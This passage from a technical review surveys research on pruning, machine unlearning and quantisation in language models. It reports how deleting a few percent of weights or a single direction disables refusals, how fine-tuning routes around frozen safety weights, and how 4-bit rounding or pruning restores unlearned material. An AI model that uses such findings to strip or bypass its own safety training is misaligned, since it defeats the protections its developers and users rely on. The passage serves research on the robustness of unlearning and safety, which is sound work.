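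The models mostly behaved like this example. Kum and colleagues separately deleted the weights selected by both searches, by only the first and by only the second. Deleting the shared weights did the most damage in 20 of 21 cases, sometimes even when they were the smallest group. After one kind of quantisation, Llama-3.2-3B scored 48.8% on HumanEval. Deleting 4.2 million shared weights reduced this to 0.6%, compared with 18.9% after deleting 6.1 million selected only by the first search and 33.5% after deleting 5.8 million selected only by the second.

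Still, deleting the shared weights alone brought the score to exactly zero in only four cases. The exception to the general pattern was Llama-3.1-8B after magnitude pruning, where the two searches agreed least and deleting either of the other two groups did more damage than deleting the shared weights. A skill can depend on more weights than any one search selects, and deleting any one of several selections can be enough to break it. The model therefore needs the weights in this region for coding, but it may also store the skill elsewhere.

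### Whether fine-tuning spreads the skill

The same experiments include a comparison that bears more directly on the effects of training. Kum and colleagues fully fine-tuned each model on 500 general instructions, then searched for the coding region again in the fine-tuned version. These are the HumanEval scores after deleting regions of increasing size:

| Model | Version | None | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
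| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 62.8% | 28.7% | 3.7% | 0% | 0% |
| | Fine-tuned | 47.6% | 28.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 38.4% | 9.8% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| | Fine-tuned | 25.6% | 9.8% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Base | 48.8% | 34.8% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | Fine-tuned | 39.0% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 9.1% | 0% |

"Base" here means the model as released, which had already been instruction-tuned. At 0.5%, all three base models scored zero, but two of the fine-tuned models still solved some problems. Fine-tuning may have spread the skill over more weights, so that deleting the same share removed less of it. The matched controls fit this idea. At 0.5%, the control lowered the score of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B by 1.8 points and that of the fine-tuned version by 9.1 points, which could mean that more of the skill lay outside the region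 after fine-tuning.

This evidence is only suggestive. Every score comes from a single run, and 9.1% and 3.7% are only 15 and 6 problems out of 164. The largest model showed the opposite pattern at 0.25%. Fine-tuning had also made all three models worse at coding before any deletion, so they may have become more fragile, which would explain why losses with the control were also larger.

The search may also have worked less well on the fine-tuned models. It picked a separate region for each version, so a less accurate score would have left more of the important weights in place, even if the skill had not moved. Deleting the base model's region from the fine-tuned model would help to separate these explanations. Repeating the fine-tuning several times and deleting the same number of weights in both versions would also help.

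### Weights that safety depends on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) had earlier used much the same approach to study refusals, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models by their importance for refusing harmful requests and for answering ordinary ones, then deleted weights that ranked highly for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

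With less than 3% of its weights deleted, the smaller model refused almost no harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Without the subtraction, deleting the top-scoring weights for refusals also made the model unsafe, but cut accuracy to about 35%. A model has to understand a request and write a coherent reply in order to refuse it, so refusing uses many of the same weights as the model's other tasks. The overlap was smaller in the MLP layers than in the attention modules.

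Wei and colleagues also removed whole directions from the weight matrices, again sparing those that mattered for ordinary answers. Updating fewer than 100 of 4,096 dimensions, or about 2.5%, largely disabled refusal. In one case, the model complied with 71% of harmful requests under normal use and at least 91% under two kinds of attack, while its general accuracy was still 58%. The compliance figures count any answer without a typical refusal phrase, so they would include nonsense, which makes the general accuracy important evidence that the model still worked.

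Freezing weights important to safety did little to preserve it during fine-tuning. After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 ordinary examples, it complied with 94% of harmful requests. When they froze 67% of the weights, chosen for their importance to safety, it still complied with 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning can create new routes around the old mechanism. Training can therefore weaken refusal by changing weights other than those the finished model needs for it.

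Later work supports the view that a model can lose safety without losing general ability, although it has not tested the 3% figure directly. Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in each of 13 chat models, which is further evidence that refusal can depend on a small part of a model's activations. In 2026, von Rad and colleagues tested seven compression methods and found that models could keep their general performance without keeping their safety, fairness or privacy protections. Engineers who prune a model and check only its knowledge or perplexity could therefore miss the loss of these protections.

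### When a pruned concept moves

Other parts of a model can take over the function of deleted weights or neurons if training resumes. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied small language models trained to recognise names in text. They ranked neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half of the ranking and retrained the models on the original task.

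In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, the deletion reduced the overall score for recognising names from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915, and eight passes to 0.928. Before the deletion, the neurons most responsive to place names were most common in the last layer, but afterwards they were most common two layers earlier. The neurons that took over had often responded to related concepts. For example, one that originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

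The measure of responsiveness ranks neurons against each other, so some will always rank highest, even if none responds strongly. It therefore shows where in the model the concept was strongest, but not whether the new neurons represented it as well as the old ones. The recovery of the overall score is better evidence that the model had found a workable replacement.

The results for another model, DistilGPT2, cast doubt on how well the method selected the important neurons. Deleting the neurons it had selected for place names lowered the model's score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. After eight passes of retraining, both versions scored higher than before the deletion, so some of the improvement came from further training on the task.

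The retraining data included labelled place names, so the models could have learned the concept again from those examples instead of recovering what remained of it. DistilBERT recovered quickly, which suggests that the surviving neurons helped, but they could have helped by representing related concepts. As in the older relearning experiments, researchers would need a comparison model to separate these explanations, one that lacked the same neurons and had never learned to recognise place names.

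## Unlearning and the order of earlier training

Pruning a skill away also harms anything else that uses the deleted weights. Unlearning by further training can instead change many weights slightly, so in principle it can remove one memory and spare the rest, as the coordinated change to all four weights did in the first section's small network. How well this works in a language model depends on the training objective and on how the model learned the information.

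### What the main methods minimise

In the formulas below, π is the probability that the model gives to an answer in the forget set, π₀ is that probability before unlearning began, and πᵣ is the probability of an answer in the retain set. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Four common methods minimise these quantities, averaged over the examples:

gradient ascent: log π

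GradDiff: log π − λ log πᵣ

NPO: −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π/π₀))

SimNPO: −(2/β) log σ(−β log π)

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. If the model gives a one-token answer probability π, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − π, which is 0.01 when π is 99% and 0.9 when π is 10%. The method therefore starts slowly on well-learned answers and speeds up as their probability falls. Since log π has no lower limit, the method has no built-in stopping point, and long runs ruin the model.

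GradDiff (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set, weighted by λ. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) calls such methods descent-ascent. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues note that the forget term often dominates in practice.

NPO (negative preference optimisation) adapts preference training by treating the unwanted answer as a rejected one, with no preferred answer beside it. SimNPO is a simpler version that makes no comparison with the original model. Differentiating the two formulas shows that both amount to gradient ascent with a weight on each example:

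NPO: 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

SimNPO: 2π^β / (π^β + 1)

With β = 0.5, NPO's weight is 1 at the start and about 0.06 once the answer has become a thousand times less likely, so the push to lower its probability weakens. SimNPO's weight depends only on the current probability. An answer that already has a probability of only 1% starts with a weight of 0.18 under SimNPO, compared with 1 under NPO. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) uses a version of SimNPO that also divides log π by the length of the answer.

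RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on activations instead of answers. Let h be the activations that a text produces at one chosen layer, h₀ the activations it produced there before unlearning, and u a random direction that stays fixed. RMU minimises

‖h − c·u‖² on the forget set + α‖h − h₀‖² on the retain set

The first term pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a meaningless vector of length c, which leaves later layers with little usable information. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations for other text close to their original values.

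Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, applied RMU to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. On multiple-choice questions about things the model was meant to forget, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 2.5% when the question showed a picture, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% when it named the thing in words. They conclude that RMU broke the link between the picture and the knowledge but left the knowledge in place.

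### Retrain equivalence

The usual goal of unlearning is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Retraining from scratch on everything else would produce such a model, but it takes a lot of compute. Yu and colleagues call an unlearned model retrain-equivalent if the mean squared distance between its predictions and the retrained model's on test inputs is at most a small tolerance ε.

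This ideal implicitly assumes that behaviour depends only on which data the model saw. A local method uses only gradients from the forget set, so it can't account for the order of the training stages if that matters too. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are local, but GradDiff and RMU aren't, because they also use a retain set.

Yu and colleagues proved that order matters for gradient ascent in a linear model with more weights than it needs. One copy learns dataset A and then B, and the other learns B and then A. Each stage minimises the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the weights that the previous stage left. Both copies then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set, with k inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the right answers in a list y. One step of size η changes the weights w to

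w + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xw − y)

When we subtract one copy's update from the other's, the term with y cancels because it is the same for both. Writing M for (2η/k) XᵀX, the gap between the two sets of weights after t steps is

gap after t steps = (I + M)^t × original gap

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. M is zero for any direction at right angles to all the forget-set inputs, so the gap in those directions stays as it was. Along the forget-set directions it grows exponentially.

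Suppose M equals 0.1 in a single forget-set direction and the right weight is 1. The copy that learned this association last has a weight of 0.9, and the other has 0.8. The gap of 0.1 between the two weights grows by 10% per step, so it doubles about every 7 steps and reaches almost 12 after 50.

If there are at least as many test inputs as forget-set examples, the two copies' predictions also move apart, because random test inputs nearly always overlap with the forget-set directions. Once the mean squared distance between these predictions exceeds 4ε, the copies can't both be within ε of the same retrained model.

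The exponential growth is less dramatic than it sounds, because the errors on the forget set grow at the same rate. In the example, the two copies' errors start at 0.1 and 0.2 and reach 0.19 and 0.39 after 7 steps, so one is always twice the other. Stopping each copy when its error reached a chosen value, instead of after a fixed number of steps, would close this gap. This would not work in general, because errors on a real forget set grow at different rates along many directions, and the gap outside those directions never closes.

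The proof also requires the two copies to differ along the forget-set directions before unlearning starts. If both fitted the forget set perfectly, they would not differ along those directions, and gradient ascent on the squared error would not move either of them. The penalty in each training stage prevents a perfect fit.

The theorem covers only gradient ascent in this linear setting. Yu and colleagues explicitly leave out three groups of methods:

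- methods that use information from the retain set, such as GradDiff and RMU
- methods that change the original training to make later unlearning easier
- certified methods, which offer formal guarantees but need more access to the model or data

They conclude that no unlearning method can be local, independent of the training order and retrain-equivalent all at once. For NPO, SimNPO and real language models, the evidence for this is experimental.

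### Moving one training stage

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with roughly one to fourteen billion weights, on four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in the same order, placed the refusals first, second, third or last, and then unlearned the refusals. The four sequences are identical once the refusal stage is removed, so all four versions of a model should have the same retrained counterpart. The experiment therefore tests the effect of order more cleanly than the theorem does, because swapping A and B in the theorem could also change the retrained model.

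The forget score is the fall in the average log probability of the refusal phrase and 20 rephrasings after one pass through the refusal data. Higher scores mean faster forgetting. These are the scores for some of the models, by the position of the refusal stage:

| Model and method | First | Second | Third | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
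| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SimNPO | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, gradient ascent | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SimNPO | 0.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, gradient ascent | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SimNPO | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusals had come last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. This was true in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The two exceptions were SimNPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B and on Qwen2.5-14B, where unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come first. The scores for the other positions follow no consistent order, so a developer couldn't predict the speed of forgetting just by counting the stages since the model learned the data.

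For Qwen2.5-14B, gradient ascent even made refusals slightly more likely when refusal training had come last. The score averages over rephrasings, so some probability may have moved from the target phrase to other ways of refusing. A low probability would not prove that the unlearned answers were gone, since retraining or even quantisation can bring them back.

Side effects varied with the order too. In both of the largest models, the change in accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between positions.

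Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds only for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the scores for the bigger models come from single runs. Results from the four seeds were similar for the first few steps, then spread out. The recency effect held in Qwen2.5-1.5B at every learning rate they tried and with two ways of lowering the learning rate during training. In Llama it held only at the larger learning rates.

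The arithmetic of gradient ascent may partly explain this. A model that has just finished the refusal stage gives its refusals a probability π close to 1, so 1 − π is tiny and the first steps barely change the model. Later training stages lower π, which makes the steps larger. In the linear example, too, the copy that learned the association last always lags behind. But starting probability can't fully explain the effect, because in the two smaller Llama models, versions with nearly identical starting predictions still diverged.

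### Whether paraphrases go too

The order of training can also affect how much a model forgets beyond the exact wording it is trained to unlearn. Yu and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.2-3B with 40 unsafe prompts. For each prompt, they trained the model on a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers, in separate stages and in all six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the two harmful wordings.

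In the two orders that taught the targeted wording first, unlearning also made the paraphrase less likely, and both wordings ended up less likely than the refusal. In the other four orders, only the targeted wording became less likely. The recency effect alone does not explain this, because the paraphrase did not become less likely even when the targeted wording was taught in the middle stage. The reason is hard to guess from 40 prompts and one small model, but a developer who checked only the targeted wording would have concluded that unlearning had worked in all six models.

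The wording of the training data affects unlearning, as does its order. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, using either one sentence or three paraphrases for each fact. Paraphrases made the facts easier to retrieve. In Llama2-7B, the average probability of the right answer in an unfamiliar wording was 0.68 after training on paraphrases and 0.47 after training on single sentences. Training on paraphrases also made the facts easier to unlearn, with a better balance between what the model forgot and what it kept.

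Wu and colleagues found that individual facts were easier to unlearn when the training text had presented them in separate passages from the facts to be kept, rather than combining both in one passage. Two models that know the same facts can therefore respond differently to unlearning, even if their training stages came in the same order.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge

Most unlearning experiments first teach a model invented facts and then remove them. In October 2026, Chew and colleagues compared this with removing knowledge learned in pretraining. They paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones, taught the invented items to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B by fine-tuning, and applied NPO to each set with the same settings. Accuracy on the fine-tuned items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the pretrained items fell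 much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged over eight methods, partly because some of these barely worked and others destroyed the model.

Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the difference. Fine-tuned knowledge has a free solution, which is to go back to the weights before fine-tuning. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier weights to return to. To lower the model's score on the target by γ, the weights must move a distance of at least γ/K, where K limits how fast that score can change. Their argument assumes that moving any distance D lowers performance on other knowledge by at least

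μD²/2 − ε₀D

where μ measures how strongly other knowledge depends on the weights, and ε₀ is the most that a small move could improve it per unit of distance. If the necessary distance is large enough for the first term to outweigh the second, forgetting costs at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

This bound depends heavily on the assumption that moving the weights in any direction does harm, which Chew and colleagues call strong. Large networks may have many directions that hardly affect the predictions, and the theorem by Yu and colleagues relies on a model of that kind. In the small network of the first section, removing one association did not affect the other. Removing fine-tuned knowledge by restoring the old weights requires a saved copy of them, and it also discards everything else that fine-tuning taught. The proof does not count this as a loss because it compares the result with the model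 before fine-tuning.

#### Do the two results conflict?

The recency effect seems at first to predict the opposite of what Chew and colleagues found. Their models learned about the invented people last, so they should have been slow to forget them.

But the two experiments compare different things. Yu and colleagues taught models the same refusals, with the same amount of training, at different points in fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues compared invented items from a short round of fine-tuning with real ones that had probably appeared many times, in many contexts, during pretraining. Recently learned refusals can be harder to unlearn than older ones while famous landmarks are harder still. The results would conflict only if age alone had to explain both. Since recency slowed unlearning in most of the experiments by Yu and colleagues, it's unlikely to be why the invented items were unlearned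 so fast.

The studies also differ in what they made their models unlearn (a habit of refusing, or facts about people and places) and in how they measured unlearning (log probability or accuracy). A direct test would introduce the invented people at several points in fine-tuning and compare each version with real people who appeared equally often in the training data.

#### The cost to other abilities

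Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, measured how much unlearning damaged the other abilities of LLaVA-1.5-13B. They tested three methods: gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output, and negative preference optimisation (NPO). All three reduced accuracy on the targets, which were either 50 invented people learned in fine-tuning or 20 celebrities learned in pretraining. Unlearning the invented people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of understanding images, by at most about 10%, while unlearning the celebrities lowered it by over 90%.

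This supports the view that pretrained knowledge is harder to remove cleanly, but the size of the difference may not be reliable. Kawakami and colleagues report using LoRA for the invented people but do not mention it for the celebrities, so the two experiments may have updated the weights in different ways. Such choices can affect the results a lot. In another of their tests, gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1% to 71.1% when the update included the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, and to 48.8% when it covered only the language model.

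*PULSE* also shows that the effect of unlearning depends on earlier unlearning. Kawakami and colleagues removed the 50 invented people in five groups of ten instead of all at once. With each of the three methods, the model had lost almost all its general ability after the fifth round.

#### How often the model saw a fact

How often a fact appears in training may explain part of the difference between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge. Krishnan and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented biographies, repeating some ten times as often as others. They then made the models unlearn answers to questions about these people. In the model with 20 million weights, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare biographies. When the model completed biographies instead, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy on the frequent ones than on the rare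 ones.

Larger models, with up to 210 million weights, lost the answers to the questions but kept more of the biographies. Krishnan and colleagues also trained models to reply "I don't know", and these models could still complete at least 98% of the biographies. The unlearning had mostly changed how the models responded to questions.

OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public, showed a similar effect of frequency. The model forgot rarely mentioned capital cities faster and more thoroughly than often-mentioned ones. Because both groups came from pretraining, this difference can't be due to the stage in which the model learned them.

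Krishnan and colleagues found that repetition made facts harder to unlearn, while Wu and colleagues found that paraphrases made them easier, but the two studies measured different things. Krishnan and colleagues made the model unlearn answers to questions and checked whether the facts survived in another format. Wu and colleagues measured how much other knowledge the model lost for a given amount of forgetting. Krishnan and colleagues also varied the wording of the repeated biographies, so their experiment does not separate the effect of repetition from that of paraphrasing.

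### Asking a model to forget what it never knew

A person who asks a developer to delete their data usually can't know which details the model has memorised. In September 2026, Kim and colleagues examined what happens when the forget set, the list of facts to be unlearned, doesn't match what the model has learned. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on facts about invented authors. For each of 20 target authors, they chose five learned facts that were in the forget set, five learned facts that were missing from it, and five facts in the forget set that the model had never been trained on.

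They ran gradient ascent twice, once with only the known facts on the list and once with the unknown facts added. The table gives the average probability of the right answer after 60 steps:

| Facts | Before unlearning | List of known facts only | Unknown facts added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known and on the list | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but missing from the list | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
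| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding unknown facts hardly improved the intended forgetting, but it lowered the probability of correct answers about other authors by another 0.25. The extra damage was much smaller when measured by the overlap between the model's written answers and the right ones. For the other authors, this overlap fell from 0.99 to 0.64 without the unknown facts and to 0.61 with them. The unknown facts therefore made the model assign much less probability to its answers without changing most of what it wrote.

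Omitting known facts from the list caused a different problem, because forgetting did not spread to the rest of what the model knew about a person. The omitted facts about the target authors became only slightly less likely than facts about other authors.

Kim and colleagues explain the damage by how far the gradients overlap. To a first approximation, one step of gradient ascent on a forget set F changes the error on other data D by

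η × (gradient on F · gradient on D)

where η is the step size. Gradients on the known facts overlapped little with gradients on facts about other authors, presumably because they mostly concerned something specific to the target. Gradients on the unknown facts overlapped far more. The factor 1 − π makes this worse. The model is almost certain of the known answers, so gradient ascent begins gently on them, but it pushes hard on the unknown answers from the first step. SimNPO should do less damage here than NPO, since it gives a low weight to answers that are already unlikely, although Kim and colleagues did not compare the two in this experiment.

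Developers may have to guess which facts a model has learned about someone. Kim and colleagues tried three ways of building a forget set without the training data and measured the model's error on facts about other authors, which was 0.45 before unlearning. The error rose by 3.53 when 91% of the items in the set were facts the model had never been taught, by 0.31 when 68% were, and by 0.11 when 54% were. The 54% set came from their own method, which prompts the model for facts about a person and discards answers it doesn't repeat consistently. The three sets also differed in other ways, so the share of untaught facts may not account for all of the difference.

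The same mechanism might help explain the recency effect. If later training has partly overwritten a dataset, the model's predictions on it are less confident, and gradient ascent on it should be faster but also do more damage elsewhere. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that slower unlearning often went with better preservation of other knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, the version trained on the refusals last forgot them most slowly under gradient ascent and also kept the most knowledge of the fictitious authors. But at a high learning rate, the version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on the refusals last was the slowest to forget them and lost the most other knowledge.

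## Quantisation, and how compression can undo unlearning

Developers who make a model unlearn something often quantise the model before releasing it, because 4-bit weights take up about a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that quantisation can bring the unlearned material back. In one test, unlearning cut a model's score for continuing passages from the Harry Potter novels to 13% of its original value. With both models quantised to 4 bits, the unlearned model scored 89% as high as the original.

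Rounding preserves a small update on average. The usual explanation for why quantisation can undo unlearning, that unlearning changes the weights so slightly that rounding erases the changes, is therefore incomplete.

### How rounding treats a small update

The simplest kind of quantisation spaces its allowed values evenly over the range of the weights. With N bits, the step between neighbouring values is

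Δ = (max − min)/2^N

If the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the step is 0.0125 at 4 bits and about 0.0008 at 8 bits.

Suppose unlearning adds 0.001 to a weight. At 4 bits, the rounded value changes only if the update carries the weight across the edge of its interval, which is 0.0125 wide. If the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval, the chance is 0.001/0.0125, or 8%. At 8 bits, the update is larger than the interval, so the rounded value always changes.

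At 4 bits, 92% of the weights with such an update round to the same value as they would have without it. The other 8% each move by a whole step of 0.0125, so the average change is 8% of 0.0125, or 0.001, the same as before rounding. Each output of a layer adds up thousands of weighted inputs, so the average change matters more than the change in any single weight.

Real updates can be much smaller than 0.001. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, used GradDiff on a model with seven billion weights and measured an average change of about 0.00003 per weight. The table shows what rounding would do to an output that sums 4,096 inputs of size 1 if every weight had moved by 0.00003 in the same direction.

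| | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights whose rounded value changes | 0.24% | 3.8% |
| Average effect of the update on the output | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Typical random variation in that effect | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Typical rounding error in the output, with or without the update | 0.23 | 0.014 |

The third row varies because the number of weights that cross a boundary depends partly on chance. Even at 4 bits, the update's effect is about three times as large as this variation, so the update survives quantisation. The error in the last row affects the original and the unlearned model almost equally. This error is nearly twice as large as the update's effect at 4 bits, but about an eighth as large at 8 bits.

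The example favours the update because all the changes push the output in the same direction. Gradient steps on the forget set also tend to align with the inputs that produced them, but less perfectly.

### How training affects rounding error

The harm done by rounding depends on how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights move. Near a point where the gradient is close to zero, moving one weight by e raises the error by about half the curvature times e². If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over their intervals, the average of e² is Δ²/12, and the expected rise is

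(Δ²/24) × (sum of the curvatures for all the weights)

Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the step 16 times as large and the expected rise 256 times as large, as long as this approximation holds.

In 2024, Ouyang and colleagues and a team led by Tanishq Kumar concluded that quantisation damages models more the longer they train, which was worrying for developers, who keep adding training data. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that these studies attributed to the amount of data an effect that came from the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which lets the model's weights settle and improves its predictions.

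Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion weights. In SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, the damage from 4-bit quantisation stayed fairly constant over about ten trillion tokens of training at a steady learning rate, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

They also trained small models themselves. For a model with 160 million weights, they lowered the learning rate at various points between 12 and 100 billion tokens, and quantisation did similar damage in every case. Under the earlier team's schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, longer training went with more damage. The amount of data may still matter somewhat, because the damage also grew slowly with training length in an even smaller model under the first schedule.

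Measurements of curvature fit this account. In the 160-million-weight model, the sum of the curvatures stayed level at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly as the rate fell. Training at a higher learning rate led to flatter regions. One run matched another's full-precision performance but lost less to rounding because its peak rate was three times as high. Averaging checkpoints also helped. At 3 bits, an average of checkpoints from the constant-rate phase matched or beat models whose learning rate had been lowered, although it was worse at full precision.

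Fine-tuning also changes how much damage quantisation does. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantised SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each of its later training stages. Training on long texts reduced the damage, a stage of general reasoning training greatly increased it, and supervised fine-tuning and preference training then reduced it. The released model is a weighted average of the preference-trained model and a checkpoint from the reasoning stage, and quantisation damaged it less than either. Each stage had its own data and learning rate, so these results from a single model can't show what the stages would have done in a different order.

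The available comparison for reinforcement learning, *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Xu and colleagues, 2025), concerns when to quantise models trained to solve mathematical problems. Simulating low precision during training harmed learning and produced worse models than quantising afterwards. Training LoRA adapters on top of an already quantised model also worked better than simulating low precision. This comparison does not show whether reinforcement learning leaves a model more or less fragile than supervised fine-tuning does.

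### Knowledge that returns at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues used MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. One score measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, and another measures how closely its answers to questions match the correct ones. Both run from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores for the novels, with full precision before the arrow and 4 bits after it. "Penalty" means that training also penalised changes to the model's predictions on the retain set.

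| Model | Continues passages from the novels | Answers questions about the novels | Answers questions about the retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
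| NPO with penalty | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

The rise from 13% to 89% comes from the fourth row, but the two percentages have different denominators. The score of 13.0 is 13% of the original model's full-precision score, and 75.6 is 89% of its 4-bit score. As a share of the full-precision score, 75.6 is 76%. The starting point is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the same method a full-precision score of 23.8 instead of 13.0. Zhang and colleagues report an average rise from 21% to 83% across all the methods that protected the retain set.

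The retrained model is a better baseline than zero, because a model can guess some words of a novel it has never seen. GradDiff's 4-bit score of 17.9 for continuing passages is only slightly above this baseline, while the scores of 75.6 and 70.9 clearly show that memorised text has come back. On questions about the novels, all three unlearned models score close to the original model at 4 bits and well above the retrained model.

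Quantisation also improved the unlearned models' answers about the retain set. A developer who checked only the compressed model's usefulness would therefore see an improvement and miss that the model had gone back to behaving much like the quantised original.

At 8 bits, the unlearned models behaved almost as they did at full precision. The 4-bit methods AWQ and GPTQ use sample texts to reduce rounding errors, but knowledge scores on the news articles were nearly the same as after plain 4-bit rounding. Both methods are designed to preserve the behaviour of the model they are applied to, but their sample texts are general and reveal little about how it behaves on the forget set.

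Quantisation does not always restore unlearned knowledge. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) set out to prevent this recovery in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, but saw hardly any in their own full fine-tuning runs. After gradient ascent with the same kind of penalty, their model scored 0 for continuing passages from the novels, both at full precision and at 4 bits. Its score on questions about the novels fell from 34.6 at full precision to 23.6 at 4 bits. Their model had known less about the novels before unlearning than Zhang and colleagues' model, scoring 47.1 compared with 59.4. The two groups may also have used different training settings. Whether knowledge returns evidently depends on more than the unlearning method.

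### Pruning can bring it back too

A small replication, its author's first AI safety research project, found the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and extended it to magnitude pruning. It used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The table gives the average probability of the right answer on the forget set. For comparison, the probability was 0.992 in the original model and 0.104 in a model trained without the forget set.

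| Method | Unlearned | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradDiff | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

Because the authors are invented, pretraining can't have taught the model these answers. The effects are large, but the details need some caution because the write-up describes TOFU as having 450 authors and a 10% forget set of 900 question-answer pairs. The published benchmark has 200 authors with 20 pairs each, so its 10% forget set has 400 pairs about 20 authors. The discrepancy may only be an error in the description.

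Pruning 20% of the weights restored the GradDiff model's answers almost completely. It also raised a combined score for the model's other abilities from 0.465 to 0.637, close to the 0.648 of the model trained without the forget set. As with quantisation, the pruned model would have looked better on ordinary tests of usefulness.

Pruning is so effective here partly because unlearning often made its largest changes to weights near zero, which magnitude pruning deletes first. In one group of MLP matrices, 76% of the weights that GradDiff changed most were among the 10% closest to zero. The share was 52% for SimNPO and 23% for RMU. The bfloat16 format may be responsible, since it rounds away tiny updates to large weights, as it does in reinforcement learning. If the weights were stored in this format during training, the changes would have built up mainly in the small ones.

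### What the rounding explanation leaves open

According to Zhang and colleagues, most weights round to the same 4-bit value in the unlearned model as in the original, so the two models become nearly identical. They say that an update must exceed the quantisation step size to survive rounding, although a smaller one is enough if the weight is near a rounding boundary. Unlearning keeps updates small by using low learning rates and often a penalty to protect other knowledge.

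Several results fit this explanation. On both the news articles and the novels, most of the unlearned models that kept some general ability end up close to the quantised original on all the scores, including those for retained knowledge. Random damage alone would probably not improve retained knowledge. In the replication, SimNPO changed the weights about twice as much as GradDiff, and much less of the knowledge returned at 4 bits.

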